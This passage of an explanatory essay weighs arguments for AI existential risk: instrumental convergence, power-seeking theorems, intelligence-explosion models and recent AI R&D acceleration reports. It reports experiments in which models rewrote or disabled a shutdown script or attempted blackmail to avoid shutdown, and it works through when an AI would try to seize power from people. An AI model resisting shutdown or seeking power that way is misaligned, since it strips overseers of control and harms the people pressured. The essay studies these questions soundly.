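That is a good objection to an argument that tries to derive danger from instrumental convergence alone. It is less damaging to the four-premise argument for existential risk, whose harm premise concerns only AIs that already care too little about people. The goal premise covers whether designers can prevent AIs from being like this. But the theorem still doesn't show whether taking our resources would be worth the effort. It also assumes an agent that adds up value across regions without any limit or aversion to risk, which a real AI might not do.

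### Wanting something and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow, like Thorstad, distinguishes what would be useful to an AI from what it would pursue. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on the drawbacks, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to enhance its mind first, because that would delay the milk.

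To find out what an AI would be likely to pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. How much she likes one way the world might go is independent of how much she likes any other. He proves that in any one-off decision, however elaborate, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts.

When Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many such decisions, she is also more likely to preserve her desires and to choose acts that leave her further choices later. If each day she can either take that day's prize or wait for a different one the next day, she will almost certainly wait on the first day, because only one of her many possible plans takes the first prize.

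But a preference for having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same offer again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, she is much more likely to play it than to take the safe option.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. The tendencies he does find may not endanger people either. A world without people might give Sia fewer choices, since dealing with other agents often requires decisions. Exterminating people would also leave a lot to chance, because they would fight back. And a real tendency may make an outcome only slightly more likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will say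 exactly 500,000,000. Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

In an online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that the one place he saw to object was the way he spread probabilities over Sia's desires. This is a good place to object, because her desires for different worlds are independent. Sia might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one, so extra metal is of no general use to her. Most goals that anyone can describe are smoother, and an agent that likes a million paperclips usually likes two million at least as much.

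Comparing plans two at a time can also hide what the best plans have in common. In any pair, each plan might be equally likely to be the better one, even though nearly all the best plans start with buying tools.

The milk delivery example shows that not all realistic goals make resources attractive. So Gallow has a strong case that we can't infer danger from complete ignorance about an AI's goals. But someone who thinks developers will build AIs with goals that more resources always help achieve can accept his results and still be worried.

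### More resources than what?

Instrumental convergence is about what would "promote" an agent's goals, and Sharadin argues that the alarming conclusion depends on what "promote" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare the action with. Suppose the alternative is doing nothing, and an applicant is certain to get a job as long as he does nothing. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

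Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative, because an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources works better than acquiring none. This is not very frightening, because an AI will seldom have only those two options. Sharadin compares it to the claim that a man called Brett, whatever he wants, would do better to eat people than poison. That gives others a reason to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat.

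Sharadin rejects the frightening claim that extreme amounts of resources work better than moderate ones for almost any goal. One dollar will get someone a stick of gum from the corner shop as surely as a million will, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

Bostrom's favourite examples, such as calculating pi, are open-ended goals, for which there is always more to do. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown most superintelligences would have such goals. He adds that even when extreme resources would help, trying to get them can be a mistake, since the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways.

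Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal's description. An AI owning more energy does not by itself make the world more like one where it has counted more sand. But this account alone does not easily explain how saving money promotes a trip to Japan before the trip happens. Sharadin notes that supporters usually combine it with an account based on probability, which raises the question of alternatives again.

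Naming the alternative is an improvement, but easy goals can be less safe than they look in the gum example. If an AI cares only about the probability that it has bought the gum, it could try to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. It might check the receipt repeatedly, then acquire better cameras to check it with. An AI would not keep going like this if it stopped once the result was good enough, or if it weighed the effort against the benefit. The danger therefore depends on how an AI pursues its goal as well as on what the goal is.

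### When is power worth having?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it could bring about. He then considers an agent with randomly drawn goals that always chooses the option it expects to satisfy them best. The probability distribution over goals can be any that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no goals, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values the agent assigns to different outcomes are independent.

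Tarsney proves that if one position offers every option that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, which gives it more power. If the extra options expand the agent's range in every direction, it will almost certainly choose that position, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

Survival often fits this description. A destroyed agent has only one future open to it, and a living agent could usually get about the same future by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources such as money and computing power fit less well, because the claim that they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

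Most real choices close some options while opening others, and here Tarsney's results become less useful. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent would be more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice that is easy to follow with four possible outcomes. An AI can Prune, which rules out one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Or it can Boost, which gives one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each. It decides which outcome to prune or boost. The best expected value it can get is:

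| What the AI wants | Prune | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An AI that is easy to please prunes to guard against the one bad outcome, while an AI that is hard to please boosts to get the best chance at the one good outcome. No single sense of "power" lets us predict both choices by assuming that an AI takes the option that gives it more power. To predict which option an AI would take, we need to know something about its goals.

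Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have both the protection and the chance of the best outcome, so no position could serve its goals better. Absolute power may be impossible, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, is almost as attractive. He expects it to tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very serious downsides. If future AIs instead face many rivals, none can hope to dominate, and trying is dangerous, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do.

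This ties the harm premise to the capability premise. The harm premise is about an AI able to overpower humanity, and Tarsney's version of the thesis predicts most about agents that powerful. (Bostrom calls a position strong enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".) A weaker AI with the same goals might work reliably with people.

Suppose an AI rates outcomes from 0 to 1, with near-absolute power worth 0.99 and a failed attempt to seize power worth 0. If it expects 0.3 from cooperating with people, it should make the attempt once its chance of success exceeds about 30%. If it expects 0.9, the chance must exceed about 91%. Greater capability makes success more likely, while a more generous arrangement with people raises the chance of success the AI would need to justify an attempt. So counting an AI with a one-in-ten chance of beating humanity as "able" to do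 so makes the capability premise easier to satisfy but the harm premise harder to defend.

### Do present AI agents resist shutdown?

Researchers have begun to test one item on Bostrom's list. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. According to Chin's review, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when it had been explicitly told to. The Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

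Also in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email in a simulated office. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him. In a later study, Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Chin reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero.

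These experiments show that resistance to shutdown can appear in a system that nobody designed to value its own survival, as Omohundro predicted. They are weaker evidence that nearly every goal leads to such resistance, because the researchers built situations with few or no harmless ways for a model to reach its goal, and models from different companies behaved very differently in the same test. Chin also mentions Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding may reward models for getting round obstacles. A model with that habit might disable a shutdown script even if it had no plan that depended on its survival.

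### From seeking power to catastrophe

An AI that seeks power might still not seek enough of it to threaten humanity. This depends first on the scale of its goal. Calculating pi can use up any amount of matter and energy, while running a hospital well takes a limited amount. An AI with a modest goal might fight to avoid shutdown yet have no use for anything beyond its own building.

Even an AI with a very ambitious goal might have easier ways to achieve it than fighting humanity, such as trading with people, persuading them or going elsewhere. The Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, so an AI that wanted raw material could find nearly all of it where nobody lives. It would therefore have little reason to kill us for the atoms in our bodies. It would have a stronger reason if people could switch it off or build a rival with different goals. That reason would be strongest early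 on, when people could still threaten the AI, but an attack would also be most likely to fail then.

An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can gain control only if others lose the ability to stop it. If an uncontrolled AI had goals that covered much of the world and gave human freedom too little weight, it would probably come into this kind of conflict with humans sooner or later.

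The outcome also depends on whether the AI cares about people at all. If sparing humanity would reduce what it could achieve by only a millionth, even very slight concern for our survival would be enough to keep us alive. Leaving us free would reduce its achievements more, because free people can interfere. Slight concern is therefore better protection against extinction than against disempowerment, and an AI with only that much concern might keep us safe and comfortable but powerless.

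Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that many forms of disempowerment would not be existentially catastrophic. Bales distinguishes between being under an AI's illegitimate power, losing the ability to build a flourishing life, and losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On the definition used here, though, permanently losing that influence would count as an existential catastrophe.

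The probability of the harm premise depends partly on what "too little weight" means in the goal premise. If it means "so little that the AI would disempower humanity whenever this served its other goals", then harm is very likely once the AI has the power and something to gain, but the goal premise covers fewer AIs and is harder to establish. If it means only "less than people deserve", the goal premise covers many more AIs, including plenty that would leave humanity alone. A defender may choose either meaning but has to use the same one in both premises, or the argument will again rest on an equivocation.

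## What would have to be true of AI progress for an intelligence explosion?

The harm premise assumes an AI that could overpower humanity. The capability premise is that such an AI is a realistic prospect, and the usual reason for accepting it is Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Whether an explosion would happen depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one, which researchers have begun to measure.

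### From AI to AI++

Chalmers set out the steps of Good's reasoning in 2010, using three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

- **Equivalence premise:** There will be AI before long.
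- **Extension premise:** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification premise:** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- **Conclusion:** There will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also has the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

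One reason to accept the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The premise is much easier to accept now that AI matches skilled people at a good deal of technical work.

The extension premise depends on how people build AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to improve in ways that produce greater intelligence. Chalmers remarks that getting better at reproduction would not make our babies geniuses, and a more exact computer copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

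The amplification premise, which contains Good's idea, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Both sequences start with a 10% gain, so we cannot tell from a single improvement which one we are in.

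Machines could also become much faster without becoming more intelligent. If machines of fixed intelligence design computer chips, and each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next, then doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to only four years. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, but adds that a large gain in speed with a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

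### Leaving out the word "intelligence"

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument with two more specific abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is an ability that matters to us, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

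Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own level of G, where δ is greater than 1. That system can build one with at least δ times its own level, and so on. After n generations, G is at least δ^n times the human level, and H rises with it. The argument is no longer stated in terms of intelligence, so it avoids the dispute over general and instrumental senses of the word.

G could be skill at AI research. To support the capability premise, H would have to be the ability to overpower people, or abilities that contribute to it, such as hacking, planning and persuasion. An AI could become extraordinarily good at designing learning algorithms and remain poor at politics. But H doesn't have to grow in the same machine, because the first AI might be able to build another system that is good at politics.

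Chalmers thought motives were more likely to prevent an explosion than any technical obstacle. Governments might ban the research, or people might not want to continue it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. An advanced AI might also decline to build a successor, for example because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

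Even if a company restricts its own research, the work may move elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that computing power for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after the company tightened security on research with its Astra model. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop, so total use hardly changed.

### Growth modes from one equation

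Bostrom's 2014 book gives a simple equation for how quickly an AI improves:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort put into improving a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to improve the system by one unit. Let I be the system's ability, with I = 1 at the start. If people supply all the effort at a constant rate and recalcitrance is also constant, I grows by the same amount each month.

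Now suppose the AI does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its ability. With suitable units, the effort is I, and the result depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | What happens to I |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | It becomes infinite after a finite time |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | It grows exponentially, so each doubling takes equally long |
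| Rises as √I | dI/dt = √I | It grows by more each month, but each doubling takes longer |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | It grows by the same amount each month |
| Rises as I² | dI/dt = 1/I | It grows by less and less |

The AI is improving itself in every row, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

Bostrom's most dramatic example uses the first row but adds a constant effort of 1 from outside. Total effort is then 1 + I, and dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I gives

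dI/dt = (1 + I) × I

If only the outsiders were working, the equation would be dI/dt = I, and I would double in ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time. Bostrom takes this doubling to last 18 months, so one unit is about 26 months. With the AI's own effort included, the solution is

I = e^t / (2 − e^t)

Ability doubles after about 7.5 months, when e^t = 4/3. It reaches 10 after 15.5 months and 1,000 just before the end of month 18. At the end of that month, e^t reaches 2 and the formula gives infinity. No real machine can be infinitely able, so the equation must stop applying before then.

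The explosion in this example comes from the assumption that an AI gets easier to improve as it gets better. Bostrom bases this assumption on advances in software and on Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposes that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

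### Five objections to sustained growth

Thorstad's target is the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons to doubt it:

- **The burden of proof:** Such growth would be extraordinary, so it requires extraordinary evidence.
- **Ideas become harder to find:** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it led to less than one.
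- **Bottlenecks:** If nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit but the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast.
- **Physical limits:** Transistors are now only about ten atoms wide, and factories for the best chips cost billions of dollars.
- **Weak returns on computing power:** In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

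He also warns that a curve that fits past growth may not predict future growth. In 1960, researchers fitted a formula to world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

The objection about weak returns depends on the scale of measurement. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent. A player who gains 400 rating points each decade therefore improves linearly by rating, but exponentially by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. The useful measure is what an AI's ability lets it do.

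Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long they take people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, a 180-fold increase in two years. This partly meets the challenge, but longer tasks aren't always harder in the ways that matter for research, and developers also greatly increased computing power over this period.

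Physical limits must eventually stop the growth of AI capabilities, but those limits may be far above the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence with far less energy than a data centre uses.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's evidence is more damaging. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He calls the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability, because Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

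The restatement with G and H avoids this slide if G is design ability throughout. The Turing example then fails in a different way, because his machines could not design anything. Today's AI systems can, so the evidence for the proportionality thesis no longer has to be anecdotal. Anthropic regularly tests Claude by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. The best model's average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This ability is measurable and contributes to building better AI, though it's only one part of the work.

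The most important reply is that the capability premise may require far less growth than Thorstad disputes. He asks for evidence that machines will become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. An AI might be able to overpower humanity with a much smaller lead, especially if many copies of it ran quickly. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A bottleneck that limited progress to ten times its old speed would end an explosion but could still allow a decade of progress in one year.

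### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if AI researchers' productivity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Moore's law shows that returns to research can be large even when research productivity is falling. Transistor counts doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. So r was roughly 5 for transistors, even though each improvement took more work than the last. This doesn't mean that r is 5 for AI, since more transistors do not bring a proportionate gain in intelligence.

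In a software-only explosion, the supply of computer chips stays the same and AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. If r is 1, the next doubling requires twice as much work and the researchers do that work twice as fast, so it takes as long as the last one. If r is greater than 1, the work grows more slowly than the workforce and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, progress slows down.

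More exactly, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes six months and r never changes:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to an eightfold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 6 years | About 9,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 18 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 16 months | 3 years |
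| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 12 months | 15 months |

These values of r come from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median is only just above the threshold, and the range allows for both a rapid explosion and progress that slows down. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

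In the table, an eightfold gain takes only two months less with r at 1.2 than with r at 1, so we could learn little from the first few doublings about whether an explosion had begun. The time to a thousandfold gain depends far more on r. But r is unlikely to stay constant, since it must fall as software approaches the best possible performance. So if r is above 1 today, an explosion could start, but we couldn't tell from that value how far it would go.

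### Would computing power hold everything up?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips as well as thought. If the number of chips stays the same while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, most of them may be left waiting for experiments to finish.

How serious this is depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour can partly replace computing power, but the total gain is limited. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit.

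A standard formula for the speed of research, Y, is

Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is computing power and L is labour, which here have equal weight and both start at 1. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(C × L).) If only labour increases, it gives:

| σ | Speed of research with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 |
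| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.5 | 4.6 | No limit |

The rows differ by a factor of less than three with ten times the labour, but with unlimited labour they range from a doubling to no limit. So a laboratory that has just multiplied its research labour by ten has learned rather little about how much it would gain from adding more.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. σ was well above 1 when they modelled research as depending on the total computing power available for it, but close to 0 when they modelled it as depending on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of the leading models. Leading models grew so much over the decade that a laboratory with far more chips could not necessarily run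 many more experiments of this size.

The data cover only four companies and one decade, which is too little to decide between the models. Which one is right depends on whether tests on small AI models reliably predict what will work in large ones. If they do, clever researchers can save an enormous amount of computing power, but if improvements often fail when scaled up, developers still have to run the large experiments.

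People may also be a bottleneck. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa worked out that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and that work strictly limited how much code they could use, faster coding could at most have doubled their output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the limit isn't strict, or that much of the extra code is of little value. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

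### How much research does AI do now?

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a second report on its own use of AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the increase may come from better choices about what to delegate.

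The averages combine very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. We would expect this unevenness if the argument from bottlenecks is right. OpenAI's September report also says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and hold back later progress, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

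Choosing what to work on has been one of the hardest tasks to automate. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, AI is starting to contribute ideas as well as labour.

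Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The improvement between models is more informative than either win rate, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The results therefore don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers.

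### Has AI progress become faster?

An intelligence explosion requires faster progress, and a company could automate much of its work without speeding up progress. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

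METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

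Other reasonable ways of calculating the estimate give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader abilities. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its view of the causes.

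Even so, this is evidence of the feedback that Good predicted, although people are still part of the loop. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

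If overall AI progress doubles, AI may be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If the contribution of computing power stays the same, total progress doubles only when software's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total, which means software must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

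Software research in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that σ is 1 and that the two matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times to account for the ideas that the faster research has already used up. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

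The calculation depends heavily on its inputs. If σ were 0.67, a threefold speed-up in software research would require about 42 times the labour, and if it were 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. So if AI labour alone has made software research three times as fast, we can rule out the strictest kind of computing bottleneck. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps imply that software research is 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even when σ is 0.5. METR's result therefore doesn't settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu left open. Staff estimates are weak evidence too. In March, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their output had risen about fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

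### Is the feedback getting stronger?

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, not just to be faster than before. Cotra argues that when research speeds up, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises faster, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at its new pace. It has to add even more to make progress accelerate further.

There are reasons to expect some further acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to this over the next year. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which its models are already good at making, so AI could keep speeding up research even if people always had to set the direction. The company accepts that its rising curves could turn out to be S-curves, which flatten as they approach a limit, but thinks this is unlikely.

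A forecast for one year, however, doesn't establish what would happen over ten doublings. A limit that hardly matters at twice the old pace could matter a great deal at twenty times that pace. For example, the supply of chips and electricity depends on factories and power stations that AI research does not directly speed up. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

Suppose AI now makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If it stays at that speed, the next five years will bring ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the speed doubles every year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, or 62 years' worth. METR's estimate is an average over roughly the first year of faster progress, so it fits both cases. In the second year, the speeds in the two cases would differ by a factor of two, which is smaller than the gap between METR's lowest and highest figures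 for the first.

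## Does the argument need an explosion, or only a loss of human control?

Nobody can yet tell whether AI progress will keep accelerating. If the argument for existential risk depended on an intelligence explosion, it would be at least as uncertain as the explosion. None of the four premises includes an explosion, but people often rely on one to support the capability and control premises.

### Why a superintelligence might still be under control

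Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, which leaves open who is in charge. A machine could surpass people at virtually every intellectual task and still do as they ask, either because its goals favored obedience or because it had no means of doing otherwise. The physicists who design nuclear weapons usually know more physics than the ministers who oversee them, but they don't take over the government. This analogy offers limited reassurance, because the physicists share most of the ministers' aims and are not much cleverer outside physics.

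Intelligence also can't make up for every disadvantage. A chess grandmaster with only a king left will lose to a competent amateur who still has a queen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the usual argument that people would find it "virtually impossible" to regain control from a misaligned superintelligence, because it could anticipate and counter whatever they tried. Whether that is right depends on the AI's starting position as well as its intelligence.

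Many things get out of control without being intelligent, such as rabbits in Australia. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI with its own goals might work against people who want to stop it.

Defenders of the control premise usually add that such an AI would develop too fast for people to react, that it would gain an overwhelming lead, or that people can't correct something more capable than themselves. An explosion would support each of these claims.

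First, faster AI progress can make it harder for laws to keep up. Suppose a government needs eighteen months to notice a danger, agree on a law and enforce it. At the old pace, AI has advanced by eighteen months' worth of progress when the law takes effect. At ten times that pace, it has advanced by what would once have taken fifteen years, and the law may deal with systems that nobody uses any more.

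An overwhelming lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for the power to dominate the world. As Thorstad recounts the argument, Bostrom expects superintelligence to emerge within minutes to years, and thinks that at this pace a single project would probably gain such an advantage. Its AI could then form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top. If two developers' systems each double in ability every year and one developer is six months ahead, its system is about 1.4 times as able as its rival's. If both double every month instead, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as able.

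Being 64 times as able at research doesn't give the leader 64 times as many factories or soldiers, and the rival might copy the leader's methods. If the leading developer still controls its AI, the developer could use its lead to take over the world, which is alarming for different reasons. An overwhelming lead would make an uncontrolled AI much harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why people would lose control of the AI.

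The difficulty of correcting mistakes comes closer to explaining that. People usually learn to handle a technology by making mistakes with weak versions of it. Carlsmith calls such mistakes "warning shots" and expects people to notice and correct many of them. An explosion might leave very little time between the first clear warning and a system too capable to correct.

Slow progress wouldn't guarantee a good response either. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some developers may carry on anyway. Warning signs may become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will notice, even if the systems' goals have not improved. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

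An explosion therefore makes a loss of control more likely but is not enough to cause one, because a machine that became superintelligent in an afternoon might still have the goal of letting people correct it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument does not assume an explosion. He separates five things that people often confuse: very fast progress, progress much faster than past trends would suggest, one group getting far ahead of the rest, feedback from AI that makes progress explode, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. For example, progress could be very fast while several companies stayed equally advanced and AI contributed nothing to it. Carlsmith thinks all five could affect the danger, but serious risks can arise without any of them.

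Carlsmith is concerned with AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from having power over people. Such an AI need not be a superintelligence, because it could be worse than people at many other things. He gave the following probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming that the premises above it are true.

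| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
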